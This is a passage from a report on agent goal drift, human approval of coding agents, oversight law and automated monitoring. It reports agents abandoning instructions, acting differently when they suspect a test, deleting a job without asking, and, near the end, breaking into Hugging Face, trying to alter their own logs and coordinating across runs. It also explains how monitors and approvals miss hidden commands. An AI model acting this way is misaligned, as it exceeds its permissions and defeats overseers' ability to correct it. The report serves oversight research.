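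The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, and had them continue it for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model usually drifted further. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude generally identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5-mini no longer did so when the record included a 32-step temporary phase.

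In that version of the test, most models described the goal correctly and put each new budget into the right stocks, but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. Asking them about their goal would not have revealed the problem. An unclear instruction may have caused part of it, because GPT-5-mini recovered fully from the inherited pressure run only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

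An agent's own record can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and the thinking version of Claude switched to the new goal. A supervisor who corrects an agent can't assume that the correction has worked, because a long record of the old behaviour can outweigh the new instruction. The researchers changed the prompt at the top of the record without announcing it in a new message, so an explicit correction might work better.

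Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but faced pressure to rank them by medical need. Most newer models recovered there, though Qwen3-235B was the main exception. Menon and colleagues suspect that a queue is easier to correct than a portfolio because it involves fewer possible actions. The inherited pressure test in the trading experiment used a single record, and a different one might have produced more or less drift.

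### Coding agents under pressure

Programmers also leave arguments in software projects, usually as code comments. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and added comments that argued against the instruction. Each agent worked through 12 programming requests in random order, and a program checked the code for violations. The researchers ran each condition ten times with GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

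When the instruction favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from zero to 100 per cent by the ninth request. Haiku 4.5 rarely violated this instruction, and Grok did so in only one of ten runs. But both GPT-5 mini and Haiku drifted when they were told to export personal data without anonymising it and the comments argued for privacy. Grok often exported the raw data when it was told to protect privacy and the comments described how useful the data was.

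GPT-5 mini and Haiku mostly drifted towards behaviour that many operators would prefer, such as keeping passwords out of the code. This still departed from the reference, and someone who checked only the first request would have missed it. Because the agents encountered more arguments as they worked, we can't tell from the experiment whether the number of steps or the number of arguments caused the increase.

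### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that drift did not grow steadily over short conversations. In one task, three small or medium-sized models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to keep to three bullet points, an academic tone and a word limit despite new requests for a more casual style. In another, the models played shop or airline customers with a fixed aim.

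At each turn, the researchers compared the probabilities that the test model and GPT-4.1 assigned to the next pieces of text. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence fluctuated within a band and did not keep rising. In the customer task, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent, and another model's rating of how well the answers fitted the customer's aim rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In one example from the rewriting task, a model with a 130-word limit wrote 170 words, then 160, and then 125 after a reminder.

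Dongre and colleagues interpret these results as a system that pulls itself back, like the self-correcting system described earlier. If $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$, they fit the line

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t,$$

and take a negative $b$ as evidence of the pull. Without reminders, the fitted values of $b$ were between −0.96 and −1.43. But independent noise around a fixed level would give a slope of about −1 with no pull at all, because an unusually high reading is normally followed by a more ordinary one. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit, and even a random walk tends to produce a negative slope in such a short series.

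The fixed level may largely reflect the ordinary difference between a smaller model and GPT-4.1, which exists from the first turn. Reminders lowered the estimated level for one Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for a larger one from 14.8 to 15.7. The study is reasonable evidence that reminders help and that drift doesn't always accumulate within a few turns. It provides little evidence about what happens over hundreds of steps.

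Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reports much worse figures for long tasks, but they come from a simulation of 847 workflows in which several agents work together. Rath combined 12 measures of the agents' behaviour into a stability index. In the model, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The simulated systems that drifted completed 51 per cent of tasks successfully, compared with 87 per cent for stable ones, and needed human intervention about three times as often.

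These results come from simulated agents, not deployed ones. Rath describes them as projections, although parts of the paper read like observations of financial companies over periods of up to 18 months. How quickly the simulated agents drift depends on the model's assumptions, so 73 interactions isn't a reliable interval for checking real agents.

### Why the record changes behaviour

The instructions get further away as the record grows, but this distance alone explained little of the drift in a test by Arike and colleagues. They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower for nearly all models and measures.

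A better explanation is that agents imitate their own earlier actions. Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agent had produced in the temporary phase with a nonsense sentence. As the record filled with copies of this sentence, drift scores rose, and tended to rise most in the models that had drifted most in the original test. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive. The score also can't distinguish an agent that has adopted another goal from one that has stopped working and is copying nonsense.

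*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model might imitate the earlier actions in its record. Much of a language model's training is predicting the likely continuation of a text, so if the record is full of one kind of action, good or bad, more of the same is a likely continuation. This would also explain how a capable model can inherit a weaker one's drift.

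Menon and colleagues also tested how models handle conflicting instructions, using a system prompt to pursue profit and a user message to pursue low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude model usually followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more than any model except the GPT models, even though it was among the worst at recovering from inherited drift. How well an agent follows its system prompt at the start is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with a long record.

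Sometimes the conflict comes from the task itself. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that let a temporary subgoal dominate the overall goal, such as an agent that keeps searching for information it has already found. In a team of agents, one assigned to verify answers may reject answers that are already good enough.

Finally, the instruction may disappear from the record. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software that runs an agent often replaces older parts of a long record with a summary. If the summary omits "do not change the billing files", the model can't follow that instruction later. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", where the goal is missing from what the model later reads, from "binding drift", where the goal is present but the model no longer connects it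 to what it refers to. In the second case, an agent might still have the instruction about billing files but fail to recognise a billing file under another name.

These causes need different remedies. A reminder restores a missing instruction but leaves the examples of bad behaviour in the record. Starting a fresh record removes those examples, provided that the new record includes the original instructions and only work that someone has checked. Rath recommends summaries because they can remove clutter, but they can also lose an important instruction.

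### Errors that add up without drift

A long task can fail even if the agent never drifts. If every step in the earlier checkpoint model has the same success rate $p$, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$P = p^n.$$

With a success rate of 99 per cent per step, the agent completes 10 steps without error 90 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to give the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

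$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $p = 0.99$, the chance falls to 80 per cent after about 22 steps and to 50 per cent after about 69. For $p = 0.999$, it takes about 693 steps to fall to 50 per cent. In both cases, the agent is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. Longer tasks fail more often only because they have more steps at which the agent can fail.

A supervisor can tell drift from accumulated errors by plotting the error rate against the step number. A flat line means the errors are only adding up, while a rising line means the agent is getting worse. The supervisor has to judge each step given the state before it, because otherwise one early mistake would make every later step look wrong.

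Sinha and colleagues measured errors on a very simple task. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. With a steady accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, they would have completed 15 turns without error 86 per cent of the time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

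The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to vary the number of errors in the history. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors. They call this self-conditioning, because a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. It also affected larger models, but thinking models largely avoided it.

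*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that when a model had to keep a written count over many steps, inserting blocks of text into the record damaged the count far more than it damaged the model's processing of each new item. A supervisor who checks only whether the latest step is sensible could therefore miss an error in the running total.

### Do agents have a half-life?

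METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how success rates fall as tasks get longer. It measures a task's length by timing people as they do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that the task requires. This is $p^n$ in continuous form. If $T_{50}$ is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

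$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

so doubling the length squares the success rate. The 80 per cent horizon should then be

$$T_{80} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50} \approx 0.32\,T_{50},$$

about a third of the 50 per cent one. The 99 per cent horizon should be about one seventieth.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes. The formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The fit is much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. On one suite of tasks, METR estimated its 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes, but the formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes. The formula also predicts a 94 per cent success rate on 27-minute tasks, so the model failed about three times as often as predicted. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to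 Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had already found that 80 per cent horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had used a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k},$$

in which the failure rate falls during the task if $k$ is less than 1 and rises if $k$ is greater than 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the one for people was about 0.37. A value of 0.6 predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, closer to the measured 27 but still too long. Ord found the discrepancy puzzling and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy to explain it.

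However, a curve like this can't show that failures become less likely within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and eight hours on the rest, and its failure rate never changes within a task. It succeeds on 36 per cent of all four-hour tasks and 25 per cent of all eight-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the four-hour result would give only 13 per cent at eight hours. The failure rate seems to fall with time only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier tasks.

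Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that repeated runs of the same task can help to determine whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a four-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of an eight-hour task does. In the example, both figures are 25 per cent. If both four-hour runs succeed more often than the eight-hour run, the failure rate rises during the task, and if less often, it falls.

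Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate in any of the main analyses. In an older release of the data, comparisons between separate batches of runs suggested a rising rate for all five leading models. In a newer release, the same comparisons suggested a rise for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test this way. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer release that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

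These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate could also mean that doubling the time a task takes a person more than doubles its difficulty for an agent. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to find out.

The answer affects how soon a supervisor should check again after a failure. If tasks simply differ in difficulty, a failure suggests that the task is a hard one and the next check should come sooner. If the failure rate really falls as the work goes on, the next check can come later. Current evidence gives little support for waiting longer.

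### Why a time horizon is not a checking interval

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The test therefore can no longer measure the leading models reliably, but even an accurate figure of 16 hours would not mean that someone could leave an agent alone for that long.

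The horizon is measured in human working time. If an agent does five hours of human work in 30 minutes, it reaches a five-hour horizon after 30 minutes. Half of its attempts at tasks of that length fail, a rate few operators would accept.

Suppose an operator wants a 95 per cent chance that Opus 4.5's work contains no failure. If the failure rate is constant, the measured 50 per cent horizon implies a limit of 21 minutes, measured by how long the work would take a person. A curve of Hamilton's type that passes through both of METR's measurements gives a limit of about one minute. An agent working ten times as fast as a person would reach the first limit in about two minutes and the second in a few seconds. Ord similarly finds that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

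A time horizon also doesn't show how serious a failure was or when the work went wrong. A program that doesn't run and a program that deletes customer records both count as one failed task. The tasks in METR's original suite could be scored automatically, involved no other agents and placed few limits on resources, so an agent may do worse in an ordinary workplace.

Operators can get a more useful figure by recording how long, in clock time, an agent runs on normal work before its first fault. The average of these times is the $M$ in Young's rule, which they can use to calculate an interval that also accounts for how long a check takes. They need to repeat the measurement when the model, the instructions or the type of work changes.

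### Where the steering analogy fails

No single drift curve fits all these experiments. Newer models under direct pressure stayed close to their goal, as a well-controlled ship stays close to its course. A self-conditioning model behaves more like an unstable system, because its errors lead to more errors. GPT-5 mini's rate of violating the security-related instruction rose to 100 per cent and could not go higher, so its levelling off is not a sign of self-correction. None of the results gives a rate of drift that an operator could apply to a different agent.

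An agent can be right on one measure and wrong on another, as the traders were when they bought the right stocks and kept the wrong ones. The tolerance for its errors therefore has to be a list of conditions, rather than a single number like the degrees of error allowed in a ship's heading. Some of these conditions, such as never sending customer data outside the company, allow no error.

An agent can also change course suddenly instead of drifting gradually. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal, the models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. They also cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models could fail catastrophically during runs of more than 20 million tokens. An alarm that goes off only after a small error has grown gives little warning of such a failure. If the failure leads to an irreversible action, only a check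 before the action helps.

An agent may behave differently when its record suggests that someone is testing it. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that models were aware of being tested. They suggest that this awareness may have led some models to follow the user's latest instruction to seem flexible, so a test can make drift look worse as well as better. Operators should therefore measure drift on samples of ordinary work and keep out of the record anything that shows which samples they will check.

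## When people should approve, review or interrupt a deployed agent

An operator can ask what an agent's next action might damage and whether anyone could undo it, even without knowing how fast the agent drifts. The answers largely determine whether a person should step in before the action, during the work or afterwards.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents widely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which researchers found that developers oversee agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. Within a task, a person can step in at five kinds of moment.

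### Five ways to step in

When a user must approve each action, the agent proposes a step, such as running a command, and waits for permission. This can prevent harmful actions, including irreversible ones, but the user has to stay at the screen. If each decision takes ten seconds, approving a task of 200 actions takes 33 minutes. This safeguard fails when the user stops reading the requests. Even a careful user sees only one step at a time and may approve twenty individually sensible steps in a bad plan.

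Checkpoints let the user stop a wrong approach before the agent builds on it. Zhou and colleagues' experiment showed that checkpoints save time mainly when errors come early. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey of 21 experienced users, in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. If the agent takes an irreversible action between two checkpoints, it does so without anyone seeing it.

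Users can also let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Neither has to wait for the other, but the user has to watch and understand what is happening. If the agent acts every three seconds and the user needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, the agent takes ten more actions in the meantime. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. An interruption can also cause damage, for example if it comes after the agent has deleted an old file but before it has written the new one.

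The agent can also stop and ask a question. This keeps it from building on a wrong guess and takes the user's time only when the agent is unsure. Asking fails as a safeguard when the agent doesn't recognise that it is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without asking the user. The job could have belonged to someone else.

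Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes takes the least coordination, because the user can examine the whole result at a convenient time. This works well for coding errors that do no harm until the code is released. It comes too late to prevent a password leak, and the user can miss actions that leave no trace in the finished work, such as reading a file of secrets.

### How carefully people approve actions

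*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others. Knowing the risk may not make people careful, or heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

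These are the developers' own accounts, from a sample that does not represent all developers. The researchers also discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, including 251 completed suspiciously fast.

Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

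A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 97 per cent of requests are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent of them. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do object to some things. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of attention.

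Anthropic also reports an experiment that measures attention more directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it let through.

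The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and every request takes ten seconds to read, a user who catches 17 per cent of the dangerous requests would catch one in about 16 hours of approving, compared with about 56 hours at 5 per cent.

The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product, which now uses the automated reviewer by default on several paid plans. But a detection rate of 13.6 per cent is so low that developers could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

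### How long agents run and how often people interrupt them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines what happens once people stop approving every action. The researchers followed whole sessions using Claude Code's records. They also studied the company's public API, through which other businesses use its models. The API covers a much wider range of agents, but the researchers could examine only single tool calls there, which are an agent's individual requests to use a tool.

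Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed.

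A turn's length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. But agents have taken on longer tasks since then. The Next Web reports OpenAI's claim that requests to its coding agent, Codex, for tasks estimated at eight hours or more increased nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The number of active users grew fivefold in that time, so such requests per user may have only doubled.

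Experienced users of Claude Code approved less and interrupted more:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

For automatic approval, "newer" means fewer than 50 sessions and "experienced" means about 750. According to the researchers, beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

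Other explanations are possible. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting that turned it off. People who dislike working with agents may also stop long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group even if nobody changed. And a user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a request instead of interrupting. Suppose a user refuses a request in 4 per cent of turns and interrupts in another 5 per cent. If that user switches to automatic approval and makes the same corrections, the interruption rate rises to 9 per cent even though the user is paying no more attention.

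People also interrupt agents for varied reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. An interruption therefore often does not mean that someone caught an error.

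On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and 11 per cent of stops were to request approval. This suggests that the agent can recognise some of its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask when it should.

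Independent data give a different impression, with most correction coming after the agent had stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in only 4.5 per cent of turns, but in 45.7 per cent they pushed back in their next message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A study that counts only interruptions would therefore miss about nine tenths of the corrections.

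Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, although about 69 per cent of their data came from Claude Code. Both findings could be true, because if users interrupt in 5 to 9 per cent of turns, an agent can ask questions more often than users interrupt and still ask in only a small minority of turns. The definition of a question and the mix of users could also differ.

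People also missed problems when they reviewed the agent's work later. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, the code that users accepted into their projects introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. This comparison is imperfect, because an automatic scanner counted the vulnerabilities and the tasks may have differed.

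### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. About 8,000 of them (0.8 per cent) seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way.

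People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes classified calls as having a human in the loop when they had none.

Because only 0.8 per cent of the calls were irreversible, people could probably examine nearly all such actions and leave most others alone. But that figure may not hold for a different agent. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most edits are easy to undo, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Claude also judged each call by itself, and two calls that each seem reversible may be irreversible together. For example, an agent can harmlessly read a password and then include it in a routine message to an outside website.

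### Are people still paying attention?

Anthropic interprets its usage data as evidence that users actively monitor agents. Experienced users interrupt more often, so they must be watching at least some of the time. The company argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and it warns regulators that requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer.

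Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are much more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The agent produces plans, commands and reports faster than users can read them, and users are also trying to get other work done. Approval becomes routine, and they give it quickly and without much thought. They also gradually lose the skill they need to judge the agent's work, as Bainbridge warned about factory operators.

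Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that her machines did not have. Developers can train the next version of an agent on people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, this training rewards confident, skimmable output, which is even harder to check properly.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also address the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that users rarely read explanations in detail and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much.

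The experiment with planted commands is direct evidence that people approve without paying attention. The evidence that they gradually lose skill is weaker. It comes mostly from studies of chatbots and older automation and from developers' own reports, and it includes no measurements of people who supervised agents for months. The loss of skill is therefore a reasonable prediction that nobody has properly tested.

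Many researchers and regulators take a position between these two. They accept that nobody can approve every action in a long task, so they want people to decide at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Singapore's government, for example, asks organisations in its guidance on agents to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond the user's limits. An agent that proves reliable could then be given more freedom. This last step needs care, because an unreliable agent will also have a good record if reviewers miss most of its errors.

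All three positions are against requiring approval of every action. The remaining disagreement is about whether people who stop approving actions actually watch the agent, and the interruption rate can't settle it. Suppose 1,000 turns include 50 that someone should stop, and two users each interrupt 90 turns, a rate of 9 per cent. One user stops 45 of the 50 bad turns, while the other stops five and interrupts 85 turns that were merely slow or no longer needed.

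To tell these users apart, researchers would also have to sample turns that nobody interrupted. Independent reviewers could then judge whether someone should have stopped the agent, and at which action. The detection delay would be the time between that action and the actual interruption. None of the usage studies has published such a comparison.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, but not usually an agent that writes ordinary software. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the outputs, guard against relying on them too much, and intervene or override the system. They must also be able to stop it.

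The law requires oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it, but it doesn't require anyone to watch constantly or approve every action. Where harm could follow within seconds, suitable oversight may mean having someone on duty the whole time, or an automatic safeguard that acts faster than a person. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that Article 14 calls for oversight by natural persons, so an automated reviewer can't replace people altogether.

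Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after it goes on sale, by systematically collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data is collected continuously, and people can analyse it at intervals.

The two duties correspond roughly to different layers in Gaube and colleagues' framework. In real-time oversight, a radiologist might correct an error in one patient's report. In systemic oversight, a developer looks for drift across many reports and retrains the model. An organisation needs both, because the radiologist sees too few cases to notice a slow decline, and the developer's analysis comes too late to help the patient whose report was wrong.

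Neither duty applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028.

Complying with oversight rules doesn't guarantee that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

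### Assigning controls to a 200-action task

Suppose an agent needs 200 actions to add discount codes to an online shop. The shop's owner can choose a form of control for each type of action by asking whether anyone could undo it, how soon it could do harm and whether anyone would notice.

If nobody can undo an action, or its harm would come too fast to correct, control has to come before the action. Otherwise, as with drift, checks have to be frequent enough to leave time for a correction. For example, if a shop's faulty discount starts to cost serious money after 30 minutes and the owner needs ten minutes to withdraw it, someone has to check the orders at least every 20 minutes after the release. Review afterwards is enough when the harm is slow and easy to see, but if slow harm is hard to see, the owner needs a checkpoint with a test that reveals the error.

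The numbers of actions here are invented, but the classes are typical of coding work:

| Action | Number | Can anyone undo it? | How soon could it do harm? | Would anyone notice? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and search project files | 90 | Nothing to undo | No direct harm | The log lists each file | None |
| Edit project files | 60 | Yes, from the version history | After release | Often, through tests and review | Checkpoint, then review afterwards |
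| Run tests in a sandbox | 35 | Yes | Slowly, through wasted time | Yes | Interrupt if the agent repeats itself |
| Change a test database | 5 | Yes, from a copy | No harm to customers | Yes | None |
| Install software the project already uses | 4 | Mostly | Usually slowly | Sometimes | Review afterwards |
| Install new software from the internet | 2 | Not everything it does | Within seconds | Rarely | Approval |
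| Save the code to an online store | 1 | Not if the store is public | Within minutes | Not always | Allow only the private store |
| Read the live database password | 1 | Not after a leak | Within seconds | Rarely | Block |
| Change the live database | 1 | Only with a good backup | Within seconds | Perhaps days later | A person runs it |
| Release the new version | 1 | Yes, but not its effect on customers | Within minutes | Yes, from the orders | Approval, then close monitoring |

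A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer and often from the internet. This restriction makes the 35 test runs safe to leave unattended.

The owner has to decide on four individual actions: two software installations, the database change and the release. Two checkpoints are also worthwhile, one for the plan and one for the first working version, because the agent would otherwise build on any mistake in them. If each decision takes three minutes, each checkpoint five and the final review 20, the total is 42 minutes. Approving all 200 actions at ten seconds each would take 33 minutes, and the owner would still have to do the final review. At three minutes each, the approvals alone would take ten hours.

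Companies that make coding agents already sort actions in a similar way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent freely read files and edit those inside the project, and sends most other actions to a reviewing model. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same principle. Everyday actions run freely in a sandbox, while riskier ones, such as blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders, stop for review. In both products, another model can decide instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version.

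The owner should classify actions by their effect, since the same command can be harmless or disastrous. For example, a command that routinely saves code to the team's private repository would leak the code if it saved to a public one. An agent can also write a dangerous command into a file and then run the file, which looks like an ordinary test. A person who reads only the file's name would probably approve it, but the sandbox's limits would still apply.

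People may not read approval requests even when there are fewer of them. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. It is therefore safer not to give the agent the means to take the most harmful actions. In the example, the agent never receives the live database password. It writes the script that changes the database, and a person tests the script on a copy, confirms that a recent backup works and then runs the script on the live database.

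The person who runs the script can also record their own view before seeing the agent's, which Mitchell and colleagues call a pre-commitment mechanism. For example, the owner might write down that adding discount codes should create one new table and leave existing orders unchanged. If the test on the copy then changes 40,000 orders, the mismatch is hard to overlook. Without that note, a confident explanation from the agent might make the changes seem normal.

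The owner also needs to check the table's classifications. After the task, they can review a few of the actions that ran without approval to see whether the table classified them correctly. If one of the 90 file reads opened a list of customers' addresses, the owner should block the agent's access to that folder. If the agent attempts something the table doesn't cover, such as emailing a supplier, it should wait for a person's approval by default. The owner can add a row for that action once it is clear what the action can do.

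## Automatic monitoring of deployed agents and the time it takes to stop them

The shop owner in the last example decides on four actions and lets nearly all the others run. One person can review 200 actions afterwards, but a company whose agents take thousands a day needs software that monitors every action and alerts a person when something looks wrong. The monitoring is then continuous, but people intervene only occasionally. This is a form of event-triggered correction, but the sensor is often another AI model, which can misjudge what it reads.

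### From the record to the restart

The monitor can only check what the software records. A full record includes the agent's instructions, its requests to tools, the tools' replies and whatever the model writes about its reasoning before it acts. The agent must not be able to change this record. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of the agents had tried to alter their own outputs and message logs, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read.

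The simplest monitor scores each action separately. This works for an action that is dangerous by itself, such as deleting a database, but, like step-by-step approval, it can miss a bad plan. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the whole session so far and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary.

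A sequence of actions can be much stronger evidence of harm than a single action. Suppose one session in 5,000 is harmful, and an action such as opening a file unrelated to the task is three times as common in harmful sessions as in ordinary ones. After one such action, the chance that the session is harmful is only about 1 in 1,700. If the actions are independent evidence, each further one triples the odds, so after eight the session is more likely to be harmful than not. The monitor also has to count normal behaviour as evidence of a normal session, because otherwise every long session would eventually raise an alarm.

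Monitoring each session as a whole may still be too narrow. In the Hugging Face case, agents in supposedly separate runs shared information, so a monitor that read one run at a time would have covered only part of the plan. OpenAI now intends to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate.

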